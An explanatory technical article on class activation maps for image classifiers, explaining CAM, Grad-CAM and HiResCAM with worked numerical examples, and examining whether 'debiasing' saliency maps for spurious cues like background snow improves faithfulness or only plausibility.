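# Debiasing class activation maps: whether saliency explanations can be corrected for spurious bias

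## How a class activation map is made, and what a spurious cue is

A class activation map, or CAM, is a heatmap that shows which parts of an image supported a neural network's choice of class for that image. It is one kind of saliency map, which is any heatmap that scores the parts of an image by their importance for a model's output. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced and named the method in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) extended it to a much wider range of networks in *Grad-CAM*, and Grad-CAM is now the most used CAM method.

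People use these maps to check whether a network bases its answer on the right part of the image. Often the bright area lies instead on the background, a caption, or a label in the corner of an X-ray. Several research groups have therefore proposed ways to correct, or "debias", the map. A corrected map may agree better with what the network uses (faithfulness), or only with what a person expects to see (plausibility). If the network does use the background, moving the bright area to the object makes the map more plausible but less faithful. Which of the two each correction method improves is an open question.

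### From an image to a class score

Most of the networks concerned are convolutional neural networks. Such a network receives an image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), and passes it through a series of layers. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights called a filter, often three cells by three, slides across the input. At each position the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and writes the sum into the corresponding cell of a new grid, called a feature map. The map's values are high where the input resembles the filter's pattern and low elsewhere. Each layer has many filters and so produces many feature maps, which together form the input of the next layer. Filters in the early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, while those in the last layers tend to respond to larger patterns such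 as fur, a wheel or a face.

Training sets all these weights. The network processes many labeled images, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the correct class's score. The labels identify what is in each image but not where it is, so if every dog in the training set stands in snow, nothing in the labels separates the dog from the snow.

The grids shrink on their way through the network. In the version of VGGnet (a standard image classifier) that Zhou and colleagues built, the last convolutional layer puts out 1,024 feature maps of only 14 × 14 cells. From these the network has to produce one number per class, and it does so in two steps. The first step, global average pooling, replaces each feature map by the average of its cells. Writing Aₖ(i, j) for the value of feature map k in row i and column j, and Z for the number of cells, the average is

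Fₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

The second step is a weighted sum of these averages. For a given class, each feature map has a weight wₖ, fixed in training, and the class score is

S = Σₖ wₖ Fₖ

A final operation, the softmax, turns the class scores into probabilities that add up to one. CAMs explain a class's score before the softmax.

### The map itself

Averaging discards position: after pooling, the network has a number for "how much snow" but none for "where". The observation behind CAM is that the position is easy to recover, because the class score is a sum over feature maps of a sum over cells, and the order of the two sums makes no difference. Summing over the feature maps first gives one value per cell,

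M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

and this grid M is the class activation map. Its average is the class score S, provided that the network adds no constant to the score; Zhou and colleagues set that constant to zero, having found that it hardly affected classification. (They also write the pooling step as a sum rather than an average, so that in their notation the score is the total of the map. The heatmap is the same.)

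For example, suppose the last layer of a very small network has two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells. One comes from a filter that responds to dogs, and it has a 4 in the top-left cell, where the dog is. The other comes from a filter that responds to snow, and it has a 2 in the bottom-right cell. All other cells are zero. For the class "dog", the network has learned a weight of 0.5 for the dog map and 1.5 for the snow map.

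| Cell | Dog feature map | Snow feature map | CAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.3125 |

The averages of the two feature maps are 1 and 0.5, so the class score is 0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. The class activation map has a value of 0.5 × 4 = 2 on the dog and 1.5 × 2 = 3 on the snow, and its average is 5/4 = 1.25, which equals the class score. The brightest cell in the explanation for "dog" is therefore a patch of snow. The formula is still correct, since the snow contributes 0.75 of the 1.25 points and the dog 0.5, the same 3:2 ratio as their values in the map.

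Each class has its own weights, so the same image yields a different map for each class. For a photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, while the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

A real map has more cells than this one, but not many. With an input of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size, each cell of a 14 × 14 map covers 16 × 16 pixels. To lay the map over the photograph, software enlarges it, usually by interpolating between neighbouring cells. This produces the smooth blobs seen in published heatmaps, but adds no detail to the original grid. Selvaraju and colleagues show a case where their maps missed the bicycles in a picture, and suggest that the frames were too thin for a 14 × 14 grid. Resolution also affects how well the maps locate objects. The original GoogLeNet, another standard classifier, ends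 in a 7 × 7 grid. When Zhou and colleagues removed its last layers to get a 14 × 14 grid, the share of images on which the network misclassified the object or drew an inadequate box round it fell from 60.1% to 56.4%, even though the share it misclassified rose from 31.9% to 35.0%.

The box-drawing test reflects a second use that CAMs have had from the start, which is locating objects. The 2015 paper presented them largely as a way to do this without training on hand-drawn boxes. On the test set of ILSVRC, a large annual image-recognition contest, its best version had an error rate of 37.1%, counting five guesses per image, close to the 34.2% of an older network trained on such boxes. Highlighted snow is a mistake when the map is used to find a dog, but it may be the most useful part of the map when the aim is to explain the network. Many later papers use CAMs for both purposes at once, and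 they often judge an explanation by a localisation score.

### Grad-CAM

The formula for M needs a network in which pooled feature maps feed straight into the class scores. Many classifiers have further layers in between, and converting them costs accuracy: the error of VGGnet on single guesses rose from 31.2% to 33.4% in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, that of the older AlexNet from 42.6% to 51.1%. Grad-CAM avoids the conversion. It takes the weight of each feature map from the gradient of the class score, that is, from how much the score would change if a cell of the feature map changed slightly. The gradient has one value per cell, and Grad-CAM averages them:

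αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The map is then the weighted sum of feature maps, with every negative value set to zero:

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j) )

ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The method can use any layer with a computable gradient, so it works on image-captioning and question-answering networks as well as on classifiers. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer because its features are closest to whole objects and still have a position in the image. Maps made from earlier layers located objects progressively worse.

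In the architecture that CAM requires, CAM and Grad-CAM produce the same map up to a constant factor. Raising one cell of feature map k by a small amount raises the average Fₖ by 1/Z of that amount, and the score by wₖ/Z times that amount. The gradient is therefore wₖ/Z at every cell, and so is its average, αₖ. In the example Z is 4, so the Grad-CAM weights are 0.125 and 0.375, and the map has 0.5 on the dog and 0.75 on the snow, a quarter of the CAM values. Plotting software rescales each map to its own maximum, so the two heatmaps look identical.

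The two methods agree except where CAM's values are negative, because only Grad-CAM applies a ReLU, which sets those values to zero. The claim that Grad-CAM strictly generalises CAM omits this exception. If the snow map had a weight of −1.5, so that snow counted against "dog", the bottom-right cell would be −3 in CAM and 0 in Grad-CAM. The Grad-CAM heatmap would show a bright dog on a neutral background, even though the snow had pushed the class score below zero. Selvaraju and colleagues justify the ReLU by their interest in features that count in favour of the class, and add that negative cells probably belong to other objects. In their localisation test, removing the ReLU raised the error in drawing boxes from 59.7% to 75.0%. This shows that clipping helps to find the object, but it doesn't show that clipping explains the network better, and in the snow example it gives a worse explanation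 because it hides the evidence against "dog".

In other architectures the gradient can differ from cell to cell. Averaging erases those differences, so a later variant called HiResCAM omits it. A gradient also describes only the effect of very small changes, so it can be close to zero for a feature whose complete removal would change the answer.

### How the family has grown

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that propose or analyse such methods. Most of the methods keep the weighted sum of feature maps but change how the weights are calculated. Score-CAM masks the input image with each feature map, runs the masked image through the network and uses the resulting class score as the weight. Ablation-CAM removes a feature map and measures how far the score falls. Both use no gradients but need many runs of the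 network to make one heatmap. LayerCAM keeps a separate gradient for each cell, so it can use the finer grids of earlier layers.

Vision transformers required larger changes. They cut the image into patches, represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token, and let the tokens exchange information through attention. Some methods arrange the patch tokens back into a grid and combine them with the attention between the patches and the class. Others trace relevance backwards through all the layers, since a patch can receive much attention and still have little effect on the answer. Vision-language models such as CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, do not need a fixed list of classes. The map explains the image's match with a prompt, and it changes with the prompt's wording. As of 2026, some methods also use a second large model, such as SAM, which outlines objects, to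 give the map cleaner edges. Eshghi and colleagues point out that such a map partly reflects what SAM outlines as an object. It may look much better for reasons unrelated to the network being explained.

### Spurious cues and shortcut reliance

The snow in the example is a spurious cue, meaning a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but has no proper connection to the task. Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task, not the network. Snow would be a good feature for a network that sorts holiday photographs by season. A heatmap cannot show whether a cue is spurious, because it contains no information about what the task should involve.

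A spurious cue in the training data may do no harm if the network doesn't use it. Shortcut reliance is the model's actual use of the cue, which can be tested by adding or removing the cue and seeing how the output changes. In the example, setting the snow feature map to zero lowers the "dog" score from 1.25 to 0.5, while removing the dog instead lowers it to 0.75. This network would therefore give a higher "dog" score to a snowfield without a dog than to a dog without snow.

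The map and the removal test agree exactly in a case this simple, but much less in full-sized networks. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photographs one at a time, recorded how the score changed, and compared the results with the heatmaps. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps put all regions in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. The paper presents this as a success because an earlier gradient method reached only 0.168, but the agreement is still weak. Part of the gap may come from the covering itself, since a grey square is an unusual input for a network, but a bright region on a heatmap doesn't prove that the network relies on that region.

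The literature often calls reliance on a spurious cue "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed able to count around 1900. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, recounts that closer examination showed Hans was picking up his questioners' subtle facial expressions and failed when he could not see their faces.

The best-known case in computer vision comes from PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs used for years in a public competition. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), by Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, is a frequent reference for it. The organisers had gathered the pictures automatically from Flickr, and the horse pictures very often had a copyright notice on them. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the winning method often used correlations and context of this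 sort instead of detecting the object, and neither organisers nor participants noticed the copyright tags for many years. The test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures, so the shortcut worked on them too and could not be detected from the method's scores.

Spurious cues can have more serious consequences in medicine. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that based its predictions on markers specific to each hospital. The share of patients with pneumonia also differed between hospitals, so the markers helped predict the diagnosis. The network could do well on X-rays from those hospitals but fail at a new one. Delzer and Bender connect such cases to the fact that neural networks tend to rely on the simplest feature that predicts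 the label. A printed marker is a simpler feature than diseased lung tissue because its shape doesn't vary from patient to patient.

In a third case, Grad-CAM itself revealed the cue. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each word. It did well on other pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test set. The heatmaps were bright on faces and hair. But a heatmap shows only location, and a face has many features, such as age, expression, glasses and sex. The interpretation that the network had learned a gender stereotype therefore depends on two other facts: it misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors, and its training pictures were badly skewed, with men in 78% of the doctor pictures and women in 93% of the nurse pictures.

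The researchers then added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%, and in the printed examples the bright areas had moved to the white coat, the stethoscope and the short sleeves of the nurse's uniform. This is a single before-and-after comparison on a small set of pictures, so the exact gain deserves little weight. The same Grad-CAM formula produced both sets of heatmaps, so the difference between them came from the retrained network.

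## What it means for a map to be biased, and for a correction to succeed

Whether a correction has worked depends on which fault it was meant to repair. A formula that suppresses highlights on faces could have moved the bright areas of the doctor-and-nurse heatmaps to the white coats without any retraining, but the network would still have mistaken female doctors for nurses. The literature uses "debiasing" for changing the formula, for changing the network, and for repairs that concern the photograph. Eshghi and colleagues, for example, discuss a method that handles blurred or discoloured images together with two that separate an object from the things that usually appear with it.

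### Three places where bias can sit

Bias can come from the image itself. Blur, a colour cast or a night-time exposure changes the pixels, so the network computes different feature maps and the heatmap shifts, although the scene is the same. A correction should give the map that the same network would have produced for the clean photograph. An experimenter can check this by degrading a clean photograph and comparing the maps. Debiased-CAM, a model trained to undo such distortions, takes this approach. But the clean-image map may not explain the network's answer for the degraded image. If blur hides a dog's fur and the network relies on the snow instead, a map that highlights the dog describes how the network would have treated a better photograph.

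The map's formula is another source of error. Suppose a network gives the snow feature map a weight of zero for "dog", but the formula adds up the feature maps without their weights. With the feature maps of the earlier example, the result is 4 on the dog and 2 on the snow, so a third of the map's total lies on snow, which cannot affect the score. The remedy is a better formula for the same network, and it succeeds if the new map agrees better with how the score changes when parts of the image are removed. The clearest check uses a network built so that part of the image cannot affect the output, because anything bright in that part of the map must be an error.

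In the original dog-and-snow network, the formula is correct and the fault is in the model, which takes 0.75 of its 1.25 points from the snow. The correction should therefore change the network, through new data or a different training procedure, and it succeeds if removing the snow no longer changes the score. Suppose retraining changes the weights for "dog" from 0.5 to 1.25 on the dog feature map and from 1.5 to 0 on the snow feature map. The same photograph still scores 1.25, but now removing the snow leaves the score unchanged and removing the dog reduces it to zero. The unchanged CAM formula now gives 5 on the dog and 0 on the snow.

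### Plausibility and its measures

Plausibility is how well a map agrees with what people expect to see. In practice, the expectation is an object mask, a grid G with a 1 wherever the object is and a 0 everywhere else. The definition doesn't refer to the network, so anyone with the map and the mask can compute plausibility. Eshghi and colleagues call it localisation, and *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training networks with such masks, calls it attention alignment.

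The simplest measure is the share of the map's mass that lies inside the mask. For a map M without negative values it is

P = Σᵢⱼ M(i, j) G(i, j) / Σᵢⱼ M(i, j)

The original map has 2 on the dog and 3 on the snow, so P is 2/5, or 40%. A map with all its mass on the dog scores 100%. A map with the same value in all four cells scores 25%, because the dog takes up a quarter of the image. The share therefore means little without the object's area. In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise crop diseases from photographs in which the leaf fills most of the frame. Even a uniform map of such a photograph would have most of its mass on the leaf.

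Intersection over union, or IoU, compares shapes. One picks a threshold, takes the set B of cells at or above it, and divides the number of cells that B and the mask share by the number that belong to at least one of them:

IoU = |B ∩ G| / |B ∪ G|

With a threshold at half the map's maximum, both the dog cell and the snow cell of the original map count as bright, and the IoU is 1/2. At 80% of the maximum, only the snow cell does, and the IoU is 0. A comparison between two methods can therefore depend on the threshold. Hundal and colleagues still prefer IoU to the "pointing game", a looser test that counts a map as correct if its brightest pixel lies on the object. A map with 3 on the dog and 2.9 on the snow would pass this test.

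All these measures are limited because a spurious cue can lie inside the mask. The face that revealed a nurse's sex, for example, is part of any outline of the nurse. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) provide a less obvious case in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*. They trained a network to tell 38 hand signs apart. In all eight photographs they chose to illustrate its heatmaps, the brightest area is on the signing hand, even in front of coloured lockers or a whiteboard full of writing. The network's accuracy was 96.37% when the same people appeared in the training and test pictures, but 85.18% on six of the 36 signers when those six were kept out of training. Ahmed and Syfullah attribute the gap to the network recognising familiar signers instead of signs. The gap does not prove this, because unfamiliar hands may be harder to classify. But if the network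 does use such a shortcut, the cue is probably on the hand, and no mask of the hand could separate it from the position of the fingers.

### Faithfulness and its measures

Faithfulness is how well a map agrees with what the model actually uses. To make this exact, one needs the effect of a region R on the score, which is the difference between the score for the whole image x and the score once R is gone:

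Δ(R) = S(x) − S(x without R)

A map is faithful to the extent that its brighter regions have larger effects. In the dog-and-snow network, the effect is 0.75 for the snow and 0.5 for the dog. The map's values have the same ratio, so the original map is faithful even though only 40% of its mass is on the dog. Eshghi and colleagues describe such a map as "faithful to a bad reason". Moving all of the mass to the dog makes the map fully plausible but unfaithful, because the snow has the largest effect and now gets the same value as the two empty cells.

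A real image has too many regions to test them all, so researchers use summaries, most commonly deletion and insertion curves. For deletion, they rank the pixels by their value in the map, remove them in batches from highest to lowest, and record the class probability after each batch. If the map is faithful, the probability drops sharply early on and the area under the curve is small. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a faithful map gives a large area.

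For the small network, the curve can plot the score as a fraction of 1.25 instead of the probability. Removing cells in the order of the original map takes out the snow first and the dog second, so the curve runs 1, 0.4, 0, 0, 0 and the area under it is 0.225. The order of the dog-only map takes out the dog first, but the other three cells are tied at zero, so the snow may come second, third or last. The area averages 0.425 over these three cases. A random order of all four cells gives an average of 0.5.

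The false map still does better than chance because the dog does contribute something. This affects how to read published results, many of which rest on a comparison with a random order. Ahmed and Syfullah removed pixels from 200 test images and found a deletion area of 0.081 for Grad-CAM against 0.211 for random order, and an insertion area of 0.888 against 0.605. These clear differences show that the bright area affects the network's output, but a map that left out a second important area could also have beaten the random order.

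The curves also depend only on the ranking of the pixels, so a map with 100 on the snow and 1 on the dog would get the same 0.225 as the original, although it greatly understates the dog's importance.

The insertion and deletion tests can disagree in a real network, unlike in the small network, where contributions add up and the insertion area is always one minus the deletion area. Mandal and colleagues tested Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, a variant that puts more weight on positive gradients. The deletion areas were 0.356 and 0.340, both worse than the 0.225 of a random order. The insertion areas were 0.932 and 0.925, slightly better than the random order's 0.902. They attribute the poor deletion results to signs of disease being spread over the whole leaf. Cutting out one compact bright patch leaves plenty of diseased tissue, whereas random deletion damages every part of the leaf. They therefore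 discount deletion on these images and rely on the other measures. The explanation is reasonable, but the insertion results give it little support, because a random order already scores so high that a good map can't score much higher.

The result also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. Mandal and colleagues, like Ahmed and Syfullah, fade them into a blurred copy of the image, while Hundal and colleagues set them to zero. In either case, some of the fall in probability may come from the damage itself, as with the grey squares in Selvaraju and colleagues' covering test. Deletion areas from different papers are therefore not comparable.

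#### Pixel tests and coarse maps

Class activation maps are too coarse for tests that work on single pixels. One such test, faithfulness correlation, changes individual pixels and correlates their values in the map with the change in the prediction. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, applied it to four CAM methods on three networks and three sets of images. All 36 correlations lay between −0.036 and 0.069. All the pixels under one cell of the map get nearly the same value, so the map contains no information about which of them matters most. One would therefore expect a near-zero correlation even from a map that had found the right area.

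Caicedo and colleagues replaced this test with one that masks patches 32 pixels wide on images of 224 pixels. They score each method by the area of the drop in probability, so higher is better. Grad-CAM averaged 0.614, Grad-CAM++ 0.604, their own method 0.600 and Eigen-CAM 0.582. Patches match the resolution of the maps much better than pixels do. However, the comparison has no baseline that masks patches in random order, so it ranks the four methods without showing how far any of them is from chance.

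The same experiment is evidence against judging a map by its sharpness. Eigen-CAM gave the most concentrated maps in every configuration but had the lowest average score in the patch test. That low score may have another cause, since Eigen-CAM takes the dominant pattern in the feature maps and ignores the class in question, but a concentrated map is still not evidence that the network depends on the region it highlights.

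#### Confidence drop

Average confidence drop asks whether the highlighted part of the image is enough for the network's answer. One scales the map to run from 0 to 1, multiplies the image by it so that dark regions disappear, and runs the network again. With Yₙ for the class probability on the full image n and Oₙ for the probability on the masked image, the measure over N images is

Average drop = (100/N) Σₙ max(0, Yₙ − Oₙ) / Yₙ

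and lower is better. Its weakness is that it penalises small maps. A map that is bright everywhere masks nothing and gets a perfect score of 0%, although it contains no information. The table gives the results for the dog-and-snow network, again with scores in place of probabilities and the four cells standing in for the image.

| Map | Mass on the dog | IoU at half the maximum | Deletion area (lower is better) | Confidence drop (lower is better) |
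|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 2 on the dog, 3 on the snow | 40% | 0.5 | 0.225 | 13% |
| Dog only | 100% | 1 | 0.425 | 60% |
| Same value everywhere | 25% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0% |

The dog-only map scores best on both measures of plausibility, the original map scores best on deletion, and the empty map has the smallest drop in confidence. A paper that reported only one of these measures could recommend any of the three maps, depending on the measure.

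Real figures show the same sensitivity to size. On the hand signs, the average drop was 53.71% for Grad-CAM and 97.40% for Grad-CAM++, whose maps fit tightly round the fingers. Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the compact maps are less faithful because they leave out parts of the hand that the network also uses. The deletion and insertion scores partly support this conclusion. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.110 on deletion and 0.774 on insertion, somewhat worse than Grad-CAM on both. But those scores are still far better than a random order would give, whereas an average drop of 97.40% looks like complete failure. Probably Grad-CAM++ does omit some evidence and average drop exaggerates the omission, since a photograph with little left but a few fingers is unlike anything in the training set. Mandal and colleagues also found a larger average drop for Grad-CAM++ on leaves, 61.6% against 41.5% for Grad-CAM,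 again with more compact maps. Their result is not independent confirmation, because Ahmed and Syfullah co-authored that paper and used the same procedure.

### The argument against correcting only the map

These definitions make it possible to state the main objection to debiased maps as an argument:

1. A map should show what the model uses.
2. This model uses the spurious cue.
3. Removing the cue from the map leaves the model as it was.
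4. The corrected map therefore gives a false account of the model.

Some users want a map to show where the object is, as in Zhou and colleagues' box-drawing test, rather than what the model uses. Eshghi and colleagues describe a line of work in which maps serve as rough outlines for training a second network to segment images. Someone who needs an outline of a duck has no use for the water around it, so a map that covers only the duck is better for that purpose. IoU is the right score for such a map, because it measures how well the map locates the duck. But the map doesn't support any conclusion about why the network answered "duck", which becomes a problem when someone uses the same map and score to decide whether to trust the network.

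Another objection is that "what the model uses" depends on which output is being explained. Suppose the network has just one other class, "wolf", with weights of 0.1 for the dog feature map and 1.5 for the snow. The wolf score is then 0.1 × 1 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.85, which is 0.4 below the dog score. Without the snow, the scores are 0.5 and 0.1, and the gap is still 0.4. The softmax depends only on the gap, so the snow has no effect on the probability of "dog", even though it supplies 60% of the dog score. A map of the difference between the two scores has 1.6 on the dog and 0 on the snow, and it correctly explains why the dog score is higher than the wolf score. Eshghi and colleagues describe a method, Finer-CAM, that explains such differences. If there were a third class, "cat", that gained nothing from snow, the snow would affect the probability again. So a map without the snow can be faithful,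 provided that its maker states which comparison it explains and the cue cancels out in that comparison.

Whether a model uses a cue is a question of fact, and the answer can differ between networks. A bright background in the heatmap does not prove that the network uses the background, because the formula that produces the map may be at fault. In that case, removing the background from the map makes it more accurate. Adding the cue to images or removing it gives better evidence, but may not give a single clear measure of how much the network relies on it. If a network recognises disease equally well from any part of a leaf, removing one part changes almost nothing, even though the network uses them all. If it can recognise a class only when the dog and the snow appear together, removing either could reduce the score to zero, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit between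 them. The strongest evidence comes from a planted cue, an artificial mark that the experimenter adds to the training images of one class. The experimenter can then add the same mark to other images, or remove it, and see whether the network's answer changes.

Without a caption saying that it shows only part of the evidence, the corrected map is false rather than merely incomplete, even though the dog does contribute to the score. One can check this in the small network, because the average of a class activation map equals the class score. If the correction deletes the snow and leaves the dog's value at 2, the average is 2/4 = 0.5, and 0.75 of the score is missing. If it moves the snow's mass to the dog, the dog cell becomes 5 and the average is the correct 1.25, but the map now implies that the score would be zero without the dog, when it would in fact be 0.75. A careful reader of the raw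 numbers could catch the deletion but not the move. A reader of the printed heatmap would catch neither, because after rescaling both show a bright dog on a dark ground, and dark in a heatmap means "made no difference". A caption such as "evidence on the object only" would make the deleted version accurate, though incomplete.

The argument therefore applies when someone presents a map, without such a caption, as the explanation of a particular output of a network that uses the cue. It does not apply to maps for locating objects or to repairs of a faulty formula. It also does not apply directly to methods that use the corrected map to train the network, because the network may then change too. The same removal tests can show whether it has changed.

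### Cue used or not, cue shown or not

Four cases are possible, depending on whether the network uses the cue and whether the map shows it. The snow-reliant network and its retrained version provide examples of all four.

| | The map shows the snow | The map does not show the snow |
|---|---|---|
| **The network uses the snow** | True warning: 2 on the dog, 3 on the snow; 40% of the mass on the dog | False reassurance: all mass moved to the dog, 5 and 0; 100% |
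| **The network does not use the snow** | False alarm: feature maps added without weights, 4 and 2; 67% | True all-clear: ordinary CAM of the retrained network, 5 and 0; 100% |

The two maps in the right-hand column are numerically identical, so neither inspecting them nor comparing them with a mask can show which network relies on the snow. Removing the snow from the photograph can, because only that network's score then falls.

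Map correction can only move a case sideways in this table, because it doesn't change the network. The move to the right improves a map that gave a false alarm, but it turns a true warning into false reassurance. The mass on the dog rises to 100% in both cases, so a higher mass share or IoU alone doesn't show which of the two happened. Model correction moves a case from the upper row to the lower, and a faithful map then stops highlighting the cue without being corrected itself. The doctor-and-nurse retraining seems to have corrected the model in this way.

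The two errors also have different consequences. A false alarm wastes time by leading someone to examine a sound network, while false reassurance can put a faulty one into use. The same network may fall into different rows for different photographs, relying on the snow when the dog is small and far away but not when it fills the frame. Suppose a method suppresses the background in every map, and the network uses the background in 30 out of 100 photographs where it is bright. The method then corrects 70 maps and falsifies 30, and the average mass on the object goes up in both groups.

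## Maps that mark regions the network cannot use

The false alarm in the table above came from an invented formula that ignored the network's weights. Grad-CAM uses the weights, but it can also produce false alarms because it gives each feature map a single weight for the whole image, while the network's later layers may use only part of that map.

### One weight for a whole feature map

The single weight does no harm in the networks for which Zhou and colleagues designed CAM, because averaging makes every cell of a feature map count equally. Other networks skip the averaging and join the cells of all the feature maps into one long list, which they pass to a fully connected layer. That layer has a separate weight for each number in the list, so it can use fur at the top of a picture and ignore fur at the bottom.

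Suppose a network has one feature map with two cells, a 3 at the top and a 5 at the bottom, and the next layer gives them weights of 1 and 0. The class score is 1 × 3 + 0 × 5 = 3, so the bottom cell has no effect on it. The gradient of the score at each cell equals that cell's weight. Grad-CAM averages the two gradients to 0.5 and multiplies the whole feature map by that average. The resulting map is 1.5 at the top and 2.5 at the bottom, so it is brightest at the cell the network cannot use.

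Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced this error to the averaging step. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies gradient and activation cell by cell and only then sums over the feature maps:

H(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j) )

In the example, it gives 1 × 3 = 3 at the top and 0 × 5 = 0 at the bottom, which are exactly the two cells' contributions to the score. Trying other weights with the same average shows how much information Grad-CAM loses.

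| Later weights (top, bottom) | Class score | Grad-CAM (top, bottom) | HiResCAM (top, bottom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 3 | 1.5, 2.5 | 3, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 5 | 1.5, 2.5 | 0, 5 |
| 2, −1 | 1 | 1.5, 2.5 | 6, 0 |

The network in the top row uses only the upper cell, and the one in the middle row uses only the lower cell. In the bottom row, the lower cell counts against the class (HiResCAM's value there is −5 before the ReLU). Grad-CAM produces the same map for all three. A real network adds up hundreds of feature maps, whose errors may reinforce or offset one another, so the example doesn't show how large the error usually is.

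Avoiding gradients does not help. Ablation-CAM weights a feature map by the relative fall in the score when that map is removed. Here the score falls from 3 to 0, so the weight is 1 and Ablation-CAM's map has 3 at the top and 5 at the bottom. Like Grad-CAM, it wrongly ranks the bottom above the top because it gives the whole feature map a single weight.

### A network with a blind region

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, studied the error in networks that cannot use the lower part of the image. They began with a proof about a small untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with V filters, a ReLU, a max-pooling step (which keeps the largest value in each small block of cells) and one fully connected layer. All weights attached to the lower half of the pooled feature maps are zero. The filters and the remaining weights are random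 draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at any cell satisfies

E[L(i, j)] ≥ ((V − 20)/√V) · √(h′w′/16π) · (τ²/hw) · ‖m‖

Here h × w and h′ × w′ are the sizes of the feature maps before and after pooling, and ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values in the patch under the cell. The right-hand side is positive wherever that patch is not completely black. It doesn't depend on which half of the image the cell is in, so the same lower bound applies to the half the network uses and the half it cannot use.

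"Expected" means averaged over all the random draws. The random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the sum at a given cell is negative about half the time, and the ReLU sets it to zero. The average is positive because no negative values remain to offset the positive ones. The theorem therefore does not imply that every untrained network has a bright map in its blind half.

Its other limits are that the network is untrained and has only one fully connected layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend the first by citing research in which some networks stay close to their initial weights during training, and the second by noting that a single final layer has been usual since ResNet, a widely used classifier from 2015. The second defence is weak because ResNet averages each feature map before its final layer, so all the cells of a map share a weight and it is impossible to switch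 off only half of them.

The experiment on a trained network is more informative. Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG16 so that its last convolutional layer outputs 256 feature maps of 14 × 14 cells, followed by three fully connected layers. In the first fully connected layer, they set every weight from the bottom nine rows of cells to zero and kept it there throughout training, so only the top five rows can affect the network's output.

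Less than nine fourteenths of the photograph has no influence, because each cell's value depends on a patch of the image, called its receptive field, that is much larger than the 16 × 16 pixels the cell covers in the heatmap. The cells in the fifth row cover pixel rows 65 to 80, but their receptive fields reach down to row 170. The blind region is therefore the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image.

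The network's top prediction was correct for 66.5% of the validation images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, compared with 71.5% for an unrestricted network. Taimeskhanov and colleagues say the loss in accuracy is small because ImageNet photographs usually have the object in the centre.

They then made two sets of 100 test images, with one image for each of 100 animal classes. For STACK-MIX they joined the top 170 rows of one photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another photograph of the same class. For STACK-GEN they had an image generator draw one animal stacked on top of another of the same kind, and cropped the result so that the lower animal was mostly in the blind region. The score for a map M compares its values in the blind region with those in the whole image:

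μ = 100 · ‖M in the blind region‖ / ‖M‖

where ‖ ‖ again stands for the square root of the sum of squares. The correct value is 0. The figure is not the percentage of the map's mass in the blind region, and a uniform map, which has 24% of its mass there, would score 49, since the square root of 0.24 is about 0.49.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
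| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Uniform map (calculated) | 49 | 49 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

XGrad-CAM averages the gradients with more weight on strongly active cells, and Opti-CAM searches for the weights that give the masked image the highest class score. Both still use one weight per feature map. Eigen-CAM does worse than a uniform map, which is unsurprising because it doesn't use the later layers, so its maps cannot reflect that those layers ignore part of the image.

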